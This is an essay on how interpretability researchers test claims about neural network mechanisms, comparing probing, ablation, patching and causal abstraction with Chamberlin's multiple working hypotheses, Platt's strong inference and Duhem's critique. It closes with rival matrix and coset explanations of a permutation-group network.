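# Strong inference and multiple working hypotheses in neural network interpretability

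## What interpretability researchers claim, and how they test it

Interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by what happens inside it. People need this research because the makers of a working chatbot usually cannot say how it arrives at a particular answer. Developers choose the data and the training procedure, but training sets the network's internal numbers, and there can be billions of them. An interpretability researcher looks for the mechanism, meaning the internal parts and steps that produce the behaviour.

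Researchers infer mechanisms from experiments, and scientists in older fields have long experience of how such inferences go wrong. In 1890 the geologist T. C. Chamberlin advised scientists to consider several explanations at once, and in 1964 the biophysicist John Platt urged them to run experiments that rule some out. How much this advice helps with neural networks depends on what interpretability researchers claim and what their tests can show.

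### The parts of a network

A neural network takes numbers that represent a text or an image and computes an answer in a series of stages called layers. Each layer combines its input with weights, which are numbers set during training that stay the same for every input. The numbers a layer produces for a particular input are its activations. Most interpretability experiments measure or change activations.

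The networks in this literature are mostly transformers, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for every token position, which researchers call the residual stream. Each layer adds something to that list. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step from one layer to the next, leaving out some rescaling, as

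h(new) = h(old) + attention output + MLP output.

The attention output is the sum of the contributions of several attention heads. An attention head moves information between token positions. For each position, it calculates how much weight to give the other positions, then adds a mix of their contents in those proportions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. Because the heads' contributions are added together, a researcher can remove or replace one head's contribution and observe what the rest of the network does.

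At the end, the network turns the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for each token it could produce next. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. After "The capital of France is", the logit for "Paris" should be much higher than the logit for "Rome". The experiments below often measure the difference between two such logits.

### Three strengths of claim

A mechanistic claim describes the steps between a model's input and output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They proposed that activations representing Dallas first produce activations representing Texas, which then combine with activations for "capital" to produce "Austin". The model could instead have memorised the ending from a similar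 sentence in training. To test this, the researchers replaced the Texas activations with California activations taken from the same sentence about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not alone predict that answer. The result does not rule out such a link, however, and the researchers concluded that the model uses one alongside the two steps. They also report that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

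A researcher could make three claims about "Texas" in this example. The weakest is that the information is present, so someone with access to the activations could tell which state the sentence is about. A stronger claim is that the network uses the information, so changing it would change the answer. The strongest is that the network performs a specific operation, for instance that a certain group of its parts takes in a city and outputs its state.

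*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats the steps between these claims as separate inferences, each needing its own evidence. It illustrates the gap between use and operation with an experiment on zebra finches. When experimenters suddenly silence one song region in a finch's brain, singing breaks down at once. When they destroy the region permanently, the song suffers for a while and then recovers. The sudden silencing had disturbed circuits downstream, but someone who knew only that result could easily have concluded that the region produces the song.

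### The standard tests

The easiest test to run is the probe, a small model trained to read a quantity from a network's activations. The researcher runs many inputs through the network, records the activations at one place, labels each input (as a positive or negative review, say), and trains the probe to predict the label. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on inputs it has not seen. High accuracy supports only the claim that the information is present. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give the example of a probe that reads sentiment from layer 12 with 92% accuracy. That result supports the claim that sentiment can be decoded from layer 12, but not that layer 12 computes it.

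A probe can recover information from a unit that has no effect on a network's output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a toy network that adds three digits, i, j and k. Its three hidden units hold i + j, i + j + k, and k, and their output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so only the second unit affects the answer. A probe on the first unit still recovers i + j perfectly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found something similar in trained vision models that count objects, where some final-layer activations carry an easily readable count but no longer affect the prediction. It also found that some middle-layer activations change the prediction even though probes recover little from them.

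Low accuracy is also hard to interpret, because the activations may contain the information in a form that a simple probe misses. A more powerful probe may score well only because it computes the property from other information in the activations.

In an ablation the researcher interferes. They pick a part, overwrite its activations with zeros, with an average or with values from other inputs, and measure how far the network's performance falls. A fall supports the claim that the network uses the part. Researchers can also remove a piece of information while leaving the part in place. For amnesic probing they train a probe, take the direction w along which it reads the property, and subtract from each activation h whatever lies along that direction:

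h(new) = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w.

If removing a direction makes the network do worse at its task, the network was probably relying on something in that direction, although the removal may also damage other information. Yanai Elazar and colleagues ran such tests in 2021. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), they found that how well a probe detects a property need not correlate with how important that property is for the task.

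According to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), ablation results depend on the replacement value, the performance measure and the inputs that supply the reference values, choices that researchers often leave unstated. Even if performance holds up after a part is ablated, the network may still have been using that part. Hu and colleagues cite work in which later components partly compensated for ablated attention heads, to a degree that varied by input.

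Activation patching replaces activations in one run with those from another, which makes it more specific. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a simple case. The researcher runs "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is", copies one activation from the Italy run into the France run, and checks whether the answer moves from "Paris" towards "Rome". The result is often a fraction:

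recovery = (patched score − France score) / (Italy score − France score).

Suppose the score is the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris", and it is −4 in the France run, +4 in the Italy run and +2 after the patch. Recovery is then 6/8, or 0.75. Patching can only detect what differs between the two prompts. It misses the activations that make the network name a city at all, because they are the same in both runs.

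High recovery supports the claim that the network uses what was patched, at that place and for those prompts. Joshi and colleagues apply this to an attention head known as 9.6, which researchers have studied in a task where a model must finish a sentence with the right person's name. If patching the head changes the name, the head contributes to the behaviour under the tested conditions, but this does not show that the head is the mechanism, because other routes may exist. A patch can also change the answer through a path that the network had not been using. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case from Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues. The patch combined two components, one that tracked the concept but had no connection to the output, and another that was connected to the output but normally dormant. Sharkey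 and colleagues note that other researchers dispute how much this case shows, but patching studies still have to consider the possibility.

All these tests need a part or a direction to work on, and single neurons are often poor choices because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second, smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder, to re-describe activations in more convenient units. It turns an activation h into a long list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds h as b + Dz, where b is a constant and the columns of D are directions in activation space. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and few non-zero entries in z. The columns of D are the features, and a person or a language model gives each a label such as "Texas" after looking at texts that activate it.

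The label is a guess about what the feature responds to. If it predicts the feature's activity on new texts, including near misses, that supports a claim that the information is present. To support a claim that the model uses the information, the researcher must change the feature and observe the output, but the autoencoder's own errors can also affect that output. According to Sharkey and colleagues, replacing GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a 16-million-feature autoencoder worsened its predictions to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. To keep reconstruction error out of the comparison, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the intended change, D(z′ − z), to the original activation.

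Causal abstraction comes closest to testing a named operation. It is the claim that a simple algorithm matches a network's internals under intervention. Geiger and colleagues explain it with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. The researcher writes down an algorithm (add x and y, then add z) and picks a location in the network, L1, that might hold x + y. They then patch L1, which is called an interchange intervention in this setting. If the input is (1, 2, 3) and the value of L1 comes from a run on (4, 5, 6), the algorithm predicts 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the network gives the predicted number for every pair of inputs, and a corresponding test succeeds for z, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

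Geiger and colleagues applied the method to two language models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. A model based on BERT scored 88% on a hard test set and partially matched the tree-shaped algorithm the researchers had proposed. An older type of model scored 46% and showed no such match. The mapping between algorithm and network is a weak point of the method. Barez and colleagues report that with a complex enough mapping, even a randomly initialised network can appear to match.

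Published claims do not always keep to these limits. Joshi and colleagues compared wording with evidence for 186 claims in 50 papers, grading both by whether they concerned a correlation, the effect of an intervention, or what would have happened in one specific case. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than their methods supported. This was a pilot study in which language models did the annotation under human oversight, and the papers were not formally sampled. The word "encodes" may also be a habit of speech as much as a causal claim. Still, a reader who sees "layer 12 encodes sentiment" needs to find out which test led to that claim.

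### Faithfulness, and a test that two mechanisms pass

Researchers often present a mechanism as a circuit, a subset of the network's parts said to carry out a given behaviour. One well-known circuit continues repeated patterns. In the sequence A B C A B, one attention head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C holds information about the B before it. At the final B, a second head uses that information to find C and promotes it as the next token.

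Faithfulness is how well a proposed circuit or explanation reproduces the full network's behaviour. To measure it, researchers typically keep the circuit running, replace all activations outside it with reference values, and compare the result with the intact network. Many also require that ablating the circuit impair the behaviour. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which circuits approximated the network well on average over a whole task but poorly on individual inputs.

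A hypothesis can get a perfect score and still be wrong, as the adding network shows. Suppose a researcher believes that L1 holds x + y and tests this with the input (1, 2, 3), taking L1 from a run on (4, 2, 6). The researcher predicts 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and the network outputs 9. But the output would also be 9 if L1 held only x, with y reaching the output by another path, because the patch would supply the 4 and the original input would supply the 2 and the 3. The test cannot distinguish the two hypotheses because y is the same in both inputs. Taking L1 from a run on (4, 5, 6) would distinguish them, since the output would be 12 if L1 holds x + y and 9 if it holds only x.

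Another possibility, which is harder to rule out, is that L1 holds x and y separately and the network adds them later. Patching the whole of L1 would then carry both digits across, and the output would match the prediction for all million possible pairs of inputs. The algorithm would still count as a causal abstraction of the network, but the claim that L1 already contains the sum would be false. Patching a smaller part of L1 might expose the error, but a researcher has little reason to try that before thinking of the other mechanism. That mechanism is easy to think of in a network with three input digits, but nobody knows the full list of alternatives in a large language model, so the researcher needs some way to tell a correct explanation from one that has not yet been compared with a rival.

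## Chamberlin's multiple working hypotheses and Platt's strong inference

*The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses*, a lecture by the geologist Chamberlin that *Science* published in 1890, argues that people overlook rival explanations because they grow fond of their own. Chamberlin recommended working with several explanations at once, so that researchers don't become attached to only one.

### Chamberlin's three ways of working

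Chamberlin called the oldest way of working the method of the ruling theory. Investigators explain something new too early, apply the same explanation to similar things, and soon have a general theory that rests on little more than the first hasty look. By then they feel a "parental affection" for the theory, which leads them to unconsciously magnify the facts that suit it, neglect the others, and force the facts and the theory to fit each other. They may still sincerely believe that they hold the theory only tentatively.

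Chamberlin rewrote the essay for geologists in 1897. That version, which David Raup introduces in Raup and Chamberlin (1995), *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses*, adds the example of levity, the supposed tendency of some things to rise. Ancient philosophers could apply levity to a thousand rising bodies, and each body seemed to strengthen the theory without adding any evidence that levity was the true cause.

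Many of Chamberlin's contemporaries regarded the working hypothesis as the scientific method. In this method, the investigator uses a hypothesis to decide which facts to look for, and cares more about the facts than the hypothesis. Chamberlin thought this was a great improvement on the ruling theory, but he saw no firm line between the two, because people can grow fond of either. A single hypothesis also draws attention away from other lines of inquiry. He suspected that many biologists would say this of natural selection, despite the good research it had inspired.

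Chamberlin proposed the method of multiple working hypotheses. The investigator tries to think of every reasonable explanation and develops each one, becoming "the parent of a family of hypotheses". Some will prove wrong, but the investigator does not become attached to only one. Each hypothesis also gives the investigator different evidence to look for.

Railsback (2004), in *T. C. Chamberlin's "Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses"*, illustrates this with a geologist who finds breccia, a rock made of broken fragments. Breccia can form when rocks grind together along a fault, when ground collapses after soluble rock beneath it dissolves, when a meteorite strikes, and in other ways. A geologist who considers only faulting may stop after finding that the breccia lies along a fault. One who also looks for signs of an impact may notice that the breccia forms a circle on just one part of the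 fault, and that there are shatter cones, a kind of fracture that impacts produce. In that case, an impact formed the breccia, and its location on a fault is a coincidence. The first geologist correctly predicted that the breccia would lie along a fault, but that observation did not rule out a meteorite.

Chamberlin's example was the origin of the Great Lakes. Some geologists thought the lake basins were old river valleys whose outlets had become blocked. Others thought that glaciers had scooped them out, or that the earth's crust had bent downwards beneath them. Chamberlin believed all three explanations were partly right. The river valleys had existed before the ice came. Lobes of ice had then filled them, and the debris on the far side contained much material from the basin floors. The bending of the crust accounted for features that the rivers and the ice did not easily explain. Even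 the three causes together might not be enough. Geologists still had to estimate how much each cause had contributed, and Chamberlin did not expect someone whose only working hypothesis was glaciers to do this.

### Platt's cycle of exclusion

John Platt, a biophysicist at the University of Chicago, wanted to know why some sciences move so much faster than others, perhaps ten times as fast. Platt (1964), in *Strong Inference*, answered that scientists in the fast fields systematically repeat a few familiar steps:

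1. Think of alternative hypotheses.
2. Design a crucial experiment, one whose possible results would each exclude at least one hypothesis, as nearly as possible.
3. Run it in a way that gives a clean result.
4. Go back to the start with whatever is left, and divide it into finer hypotheses.

Platt compared this to climbing a tree, where the result of each experiment determines which branch to take at a fork. Chemistry students climb such a tree when they identify an unknown substance. They add one reagent, then choose the next based on whether a red precipitate forms. Research is harder because the scientist has to invent both the hypotheses and the experiments.

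One of Platt's examples is the copying of DNA. In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick proposed that DNA consists of two strands wound around each other. When a cell copies its DNA and divides, the old strands might stay together or they might separate. Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl grew bacteria on a heavy form of nitrogen until their DNA was heavy, moved them to ordinary nitrogen, and measured the density of the DNA one generation later. If the old strands had stayed together, half of the DNA would still have been heavy and half light. Instead, all of it had an intermediate density, as expected if the old strands had separated and each had paired with a new one.

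Platt does not mention a third possibility, that the old strands might break into pieces that mix with new material. This also predicts an intermediate density after one generation. After two generations, however, mixed pieces would give DNA of a single, lighter density, while separated strands would give half intermediate and half light, which is what Meselson and Stahl found.

Particle physicists sometimes worked even faster. C. N. Yang and T. D. Lee asked whether certain particle reactions respect mirror symmetry, as physicists had assumed. Richard Garwin, Leon Lederman and Marcel Weinrich thought of one of the crucial experiments over supper, rearranged their apparatus by midnight, and had evidence by four in the morning that the symmetry fails.

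Platt described blackboards in Cambridge on which Crick and Sydney Brenner's colleagues would write a new result, two or three explanations, and experiments to narrow down the explanations. He also quoted the physicist Leo Szilard, who told a conference in 1958 that if people stopped to think about how proteins could be made, they would find about five ways, not fifty, and that a few experiments would distinguish them.

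For everyday use, Platt proposed asking what experiment could disprove a given hypothesis, or what hypothesis a given experiment disproves. He called this test The Question. He did not think a precise numerical fit was a sufficient answer. Niels Bohr's early theory of the atom and Erwin Schrödinger's later one predict the same value for the Rydberg constant, which sets the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits. Measuring the constant more precisely would rule out many other theories but could not decide between these two. Similarly, a circuit's faithfulness score cannot decide between that circuit and a rival that would score just as well.

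### Causes that combine

Platt credited Chamberlin with the idea of holding several hypotheses at once, which makes it easier for scientists to accept that one has been excluded. When two scientists have only one hypothesis each, disproving one means defeating a colleague, but when both have several, the dispute becomes "purely a conflict between ideas". Platt quotes Chamberlin's 1897 essay at length on this point but omits its remark that "Honors must often be divided between hypotheses". Chamberlin expected several of his hypotheses to survive because several causes often produce a result together, whereas Platt expected experiments to eliminate them.

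This difference affects what an experiment can show. Evidence that ice dug out part of a lake basin is not evidence that rivers played no part. To use Platt's method on the Great Lakes, a geologist would have to list each combination of causes as a separate hypothesis. Three possible causes give seven combinations: each cause alone, each pair, and all three together. Proof that ice played a part would exclude the three combinations without ice and leave four. Ten possible causes would give 1,023 combinations, and the list would still omit how much each cause had contributed, which was what Chamberlin most wanted to know.

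The two men probably disagreed partly because they knew different sciences. A lake basin is shaped by everything that has happened to it, whereas Platt chose questions with a few distinct answers. But one of his examples does not fit. He asks whether the DNA helix always has two strands or can have three, and reports that Alexander Rich found it can have either, depending on ion concentration. Neural networks can also produce an answer in more than one way. Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to connect Dallas to Austin both through Texas and by a memorised link, so finding either route would not rule out the other.

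### Is the method practical, and does it explain progress?

The palaeontologist J. G. Johnson argued in 1990 that few scientists, if any, use Chamberlin's method, and that it should be abandoned. His main complaint was that it wastes effort, since no laboratory has the resources to test every explanation of everything it finds. He said that scientists instead think of possible answers, weigh them quickly, test the most promising one, and change their minds if it fails. If science as a whole considers many hypotheses, he argued, it is because different scientists have different ideas. *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses: Is It a Chimera?*, a 2013 essay on a geomorphology website, quotes Johnson at length before disagreeing with him.

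Chamberlin's 1897 essay concedes that researchers cannot always treat hypotheses equally, and that practical work often has to follow one of them first. Railsback makes a similar allowance for a hypothesis that could be tested only by drilling a borehole the researchers cannot afford. That hypothesis should not stop the research, but it should stay on a written list as a reminder that the hypotheses they can afford to test may all be wrong. The website essay adds that when an observation does not fit an accepted explanation, someone has to construct and compare new ones, and that at least some individual scientists do this.

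Johnson also thought that the first step is to bring all the possible hypotheses to mind, so the remaining dispute is mostly about the quick weighing that follows. Chamberlin's worry applies to that weighing, because people who have just had an idea they like are bad at judging it quickly. A diverse community can correct for this, but only if its members do not all favour the same idea. Attachment to an idea can also be useful, and Raup repeats the remark "No progress without prejudice!" by the petrologist A. F. Buddington.

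Platt's critics have objected to both his history and his logic. O'Donohue and Buchanan (2001), in *The Weakness of Strong Inference*, list eight faults. They argue that Platt never showed that successful sciences use his method more often than unsuccessful ones. More careful histories of some of his examples do not support the claim that the scientists used it, and important discoveries have come from other methods. He neglected the background knowledge that goes into formulating a problem, and he assumed that science has a single method. They also argue that his steps are vague, that nobody can list every alternative hypothesis, and that crucial experiments are logically inconclusive.

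The historical complaint is strong, and Platt's own essay supports it. He calls other explanations for fast progress, including easier subjects, better scientists and larger research contracts, important but inadequate. However, he describes no comparison that would exclude them. He also adds causes of his own, such as inspiring leaders and accelerators so expensive that physicists had to debate every experiment in advance. By the standard of The Question, his theory of scientific progress still lacked a crucial experiment. All these causes may have contributed, as Chamberlin would have expected.

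Strong inference might still be good advice even if Platt was wrong about why some fields advance quickly. Davis (2006), in *Strong Inference: Rationale or Inspiration?*, considers Platt's essay more an inspirational tract than a formal methodology, and thinks that both its critics and its admirers took it too seriously. The biologist Douglas Fudge, who admires the essay, gives it to every new member of his laboratory. He found that students struggled with Platt's brief steps, so he added others, such as writing down what each hypothesis predicts before designing any experiment. The added steps partly answer the criticism that Platt's method is vague.

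It is harder to show that strong tests are always the better choice. McDonald (1992), in *Is strong inference really superior to simple inference*, argues that any such claim would depend on how often each strategy leads people from the ideas they have to the truth, and that nobody can know this. McDonald also reviews an experiment in which people who used strong tests on a false hypothesis were much less likely to discover the truth than people who used simple ones. Platt's claim that no method of exploring the unknown is faster than strong inference therefore goes beyond his evidence. But a result that two hypotheses both predict still cannot show which of them is right.

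### When a prediction fails

The French physicist Pierre Duhem had raised a more basic difficulty decades before Platt wrote. According to Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, a physicist cannot test a hypothesis by itself. Deriving a prediction from it takes other assumptions, including assumptions about how the instruments work. If H is the hypothesis, A₁ to Aₙ are these auxiliary assumptions and P is the prediction, the argument runs:

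If H, A₁, …, Aₙ are all true, then P is true.
P is false.
So at least one of H, A₁, …, Aₙ is false.

When a prediction fails, the experiment does not show which of the assumptions behind it is wrong. Duhem's example is an optical experiment by Otto Wiener, who wanted to refute F. E. Neumann's claim about the direction in which polarised light vibrates. If Neumann was right, a certain arrangement of beams should have produced light and dark bands. None appeared, and Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that the intensity of light depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that one could keep Neumann's claim by assuming that intensity depends on potential energy instead.

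Platt's essay contains an unintended example of a hypothesis rejected because of a wrong assumption. He says that one branch of a theory in particle physics predicted a particle with a third of the usual electric charge, and that physicists must reject this branch because experiments had not found the particle. Physicists now accept that protons and neutrons consist of quarks, which have charges of one third and two thirds. The search had relied on the assumption that a particle with such a charge would appear by itself in a detector, but quarks stay bound to other quarks.

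Duhem concluded that crucial experiments are impossible in physics, but in practice scientists can usually find out why a prediction failed. *Comparing theories of consciousness* (2021) gives the example of someone who sees water boil at 90 degrees Celsius. Most people would ask how high above sea level the person was, and whether the thermometer worked, rather than give up the idea that water boils at 100 degrees. Dietrich and Honenberger (2020), in *Duhem's problem revisited*, separate the logical problem from the practical one. Logic alone does not tell a scientist which assumption to blame for a failed prediction, but further information about the system often does. In the boiling water example, an altitude reading or a second thermometer can provide that information.

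Other philosophers think Duhem asked too much of a crucial experiment. Cassini's *Una reivindicación de los experimentos cruciales* (2015) distinguishes crucial experiments from decisive ones. A successful crucial experiment provides evidence for one theory and against its rivals, but may not give sufficient reason to accept or reject any of them. *Crucial Experiments* (2026) defends the same distinction and adds that a crucial experiment need not refute every possible rival.

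Testing two hypotheses together also makes it harder to blame a failed prediction on an auxiliary assumption. Suppose both predictions depend on the same assumption about an instrument, and the result agrees with the second hypothesis. Someone who wants to save the first by doubting the instrument must also give up the evidence for the second, and must still explain why a faulty instrument gave the result that the second predicted. This does not prove the second hypothesis, but it gives scientists a reason to check the shared assumption directly.

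Interpretability experiments rely on many such assumptions. A researcher who changes a sparse autoencoder's "Texas" feature and finds that the answer stays the same might conclude that the model does not use the information. But the autoencoder might have captured only part of that information, or the change might have been too small. The result is evidence against the hypothesis that the model uses the information, but only to the extent that the researcher has ruled out these alternatives.

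### Explanations missing from the list

Duhem's second objection was that excluding every hypothesis but one proves the remaining hypothesis only if the list was complete. This reasoning seems similar to proving a statement in geometry by showing that its denial leads to a contradiction. But Dugas (1937), in *Physical method according to Duhem*, quotes Duhem as saying that a physicist "is never sure of having exhausted all the imaginable suppositions".

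The history of light shows how much this can matter. Isaac Newton and his followers thought that light consists of tiny projectiles, and their theory implied that it travels faster in water than in air. Rival physicists thought that light was a wave. Léon Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water, and François Arago, who had conceived the experiment, believed such a result would rule out projectiles. Duhem answered that it refuted only Newton's system as a whole, and that someone could probably build a different projectile theory that agreed with Foucault's result. In the twentieth century, quantum physicists described light in a way neither side had proposed, with some properties of particles and some of waves. Foucault's measurement was still correct and Newton's system was still wrong, but it had been a mistake to assume that the remaining theory must be the whole truth.

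Two later philosophers developed this objection. Bas van Fraassen pointed out in 1989 that choosing the best available explanation is a good way to find the truth only if the true explanation is among those available. Kyle Stanford argued in 2006 that past scientists repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives that fitted their evidence, so today's scientists are probably missing some too. He calls these unconceived alternatives. His main examples are nineteenth-century theories of heredity. Charles Darwin supposed that each part of a parent's body gives off particles that pass to the offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin did not consider that parent and offspring might resemble each other because both develop from the same inherited material.

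The problem also affects hypotheses smaller than grand theories. *A modern method of multiple working hypotheses to improve inference in ecology* (2020) warns that an inference is unreliable whenever a process nobody considered would produce the same pattern as the stated hypothesis.

Defenders of elimination reply that some lists of hypotheses are good enough. Fudge says that strong inference depends on assuming that the answer is one of a handful of reasonable explanations. Marcel Weber answers both Duhem and van Fraassen with the Meselson–Stahl experiment, which he treats as an inference to the best explanation of the result rather than the strict deduction Duhem demanded. Alexander Bird's *Eliminative Abduction* (2010) argues that in the best cases scientists can exclude every hypothesis but one, and gives the example of Ignaz Semmelweis, the physician who identified a cause of the fever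 killing women after childbirth.

The quality of a list of hypotheses depends on what people already know about the subject. Once Meselson and Stahl accepted that DNA has two strands, they could imagine only a few ways of copying it: the strands stay together, separate, or break up and mix. Nobody has a comparable reason to think that three or four mechanisms exhaust the ways in which a large language model could answer a question about Texas. A mechanism that makes a false prediction can still be excluded when the list is incomplete, but concluding that the remaining mechanism is right requires a complete list. Railsback advises including "none of the above" as a hypothesis from the start.

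Exploration can also add hypotheses to the list. In 2005, Don Jewett proposed adding two phases before Platt's cycle and called the result Strong Inference Plus. In the exploratory phase, scientists know too little to form good hypotheses, so they choose observations by intuition or even at random. In the pilot phase, they repeat an experiment under identical conditions to see how much the results vary and work out how many repetitions they would need to detect a real difference. Without that information, a crucial experiment may give a result that supports neither hypothesis.

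Many scientists already explore first, though some are uneasy about it. In *The hypothesis becomes forced*, an interview study, a scientist called Iris describes trying things to see what happens, then testing hypotheses to find the "actual science" behind the results. The interviewees considered exploration essential but often spoke as if it were not scientific enough. Platt might have shared some of this unease, since he complained about surveys that never end. But he praised Wilhelm Roentgen for moving so quickly from a general survey to analysis. Roentgen identified 17 major properties of X-rays within eight weeks of discovering them.

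### What exclusion requires

Eliminating hypotheses until one is left leads to the truth under three conditions. The list of hypotheses must include the true explanation. The hypotheses must be mutually exclusive, so that the truth is not a mixture of them. The auxiliary assumptions must be reliable enough that a failed prediction counts against the hypothesis. The small network that adds x, y and z shows what can happen when any of these conditions fails.

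Patching L1 in the run on (1, 2, 3) with its value from the run on (4, 5, 6) should give 12 if L1 holds x + y, and 9 if it holds only x. A researcher who considers only these two hypotheses and sees 12 can exclude the second, but should not yet accept the first, because the result would also be 12 if L1 held x and y separately.

Now suppose that the network computes x + y in two places, one of them L1, and that each contributes half of the sum used downstream. The patch changes only L1's half, so the output is ½(4 + 5) + ½(1 + 2) + 3 = 9. The researcher would reject the correct hypothesis that L1 holds x + y and accept the false one that it holds only x. A patch from (4, 8, 6) would reveal the mistake, because the network would output 10.5, while the hypothesis that L1 holds only x still predicts 9.

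Both predictions also assume that the patch does not act through a normally dormant path. One way to check is to ablate the suspected path in ordinary runs, which should make no difference if the path is dormant.

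## Two confirmed explanations of one network

Two teams have reached different conclusions about how the same small network works. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks to combine permutations and concluded that the networks do this by multiplying matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, rebuilt the setup and concluded that the networks sort permutations into sets called cosets. Each team intervened on its networks, and the results agreed with its explanation.

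### The task and the network

A permutation rearranges a fixed set of items. The permutation (2 1 3) sends 1 to 2, sends 2 to 1 and leaves 3 in place. Combining two permutations means applying one after the other. Let a = (2 1 3) and b = (3 2 1), and let ab mean b followed by a. Since b sends 1 to 3 and a leaves 3 in place, ab sends 1 to 3. Working through the other two items gives ab = (3 1 2). Applying a first would give (2 3 1), so the order matters.

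Both teams mainly studied the group S₅, which consists of the 120 permutations of five items. The network receives one of the 14,400 ordered pairs of permutations (a, b) and has to output their product ab. Each permutation is given as an arbitrary label, so the network has to learn from examples how permutations combine. The researchers trained it on 40% of the pairs. It first memorised those, and much later began to answer the rest correctly.

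The network has a single layer of 128 neurons. Each neuron adds a number that depends on a to a number that depends on b, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. This last operation is called ReLU. The logit for each candidate answer c is a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs:

logit(c) = Σ U(c) · ReLU(L(a) + R(b)),

where Σ means adding up over all neurons, each with its own L, R and U. The network answers with the candidate that has the highest logit. An explanation of the network has to show how these numbers pick out ab.

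### Multiplying matrices

A matrix can stand for a permutation. For three items, take a 3 × 3 grid of zeros and put a 1 in each column, in the row to which the permutation sends that column's item. Multiplying the matrix for a by the matrix for b then gives the matrix for ab. Mathematicians call a system of matrices with this property a representation and write it ρ, so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network works in three steps:

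1. Look up ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. For each candidate c, multiply ρ(ab) by the matrix that undoes c, and add up the diagonal entries of the result. This sum is the trace.

If c is the right answer, undoing it puts every item back in its place. The resulting matrix has 1s along the diagonal, which gives the largest possible trace. With three items, the right answer gives a trace of 3, and the other five permutations give 1 or 0.

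A representation can often be broken down into smaller ones, and one that cannot is called irreducible. S₅ has seven irreducible representations, and the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely used two of them. The "standard" representation consists of the 4 × 4 matrices that remain after removing a part of the 5 × 5 permutation matrices that never changes. The "sign" representation is a single number, +1 if the permutation takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number.

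The evidence for this explanation looked strong. The traces of the two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the logits, and the representations themselves accounted for almost all the variation in L and R. The team could recover the standard matrix for ab almost exactly from the neurons' outputs. When they removed that component, the network's loss, a measure of its error, rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 it would get by giving all 120 answers equal probability. Removing the components for ρ(a) and ρ(b) from the neurons' outputs made no difference, as expected if the last step uses only ρ(ab). The team found similar patterns in networks trained on six other groups, and in small transformers.

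The second step was the weak point because Chughtai and colleagues worked out how the neurons multiply matrices in only one case, the sign representation, where each matrix is a single number. They expected the network to multiply larger matrices in a similar way.

### Comparing cosets

Stander and colleagues found no sign that the network multiplies the larger matrices. They noticed that, for most neurons, L and R take only a few distinct values, and that permutations with the same value are mathematically related.

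For example, sorting the 120 permutations by where they send item 1 gives five sets of 24. The permutations that leave 1 in place form a subgroup, because combining any two of them gives a permutation that also leaves 1 in place. Combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed permutation gives a coset, and all five sets are cosets of this subgroup. S₅ has 156 subgroups, each with its own cosets.

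A neuron can use cosets to test whether ab sends 1 to 5. This happens only if b sends 1 to some item k and a sends that same k to 5. Stander and colleagues describe a neuron with values like these:

| Item k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L(a), if a sends k to 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| R(b), if b sends 1 to k | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

If k is the same for both permutations, the two numbers cancel and the neuron outputs zero. If b sends 1 to 4 and a sends 2 to 5, the sum is 2 + 2 = 4, so the neuron is active and ab cannot send 1 to 5. Other mismatches give a negative sum, which ReLU also turns into zero, but a second neuron with all the signs reversed can detect them.

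When either neuron is active, its output weights lower the logits of candidates that send 1 to 5, relative to the others. Similar neurons can test each of the 25 pairs of starting item and destination. Every wrong candidate sends at least one item to the wrong place, so at least one test counts against it, and none counts against ab.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on the permutations of six items. More than 99% of the neurons showed at least some grouping by coset, and in most the grouping was nearly perfect. Removing the neurons without this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks. The team then altered the networks in several ways, such as reversing the sign of L or replacing ReLU with another function, and the results matched the predictions of the coset explanation.

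### Why the evidence fitted both explanations

For permutation matrices, the trace in the third step of the matrix explanation is the number of items that ab and c send to the same place. This is also the number of cosets of the form "sends i to j" that contain both ab and c. A network that counted shared cosets would therefore have logits that resemble traces, even if it never multiplied matrices. Stander and colleagues proved a more general version of this result.

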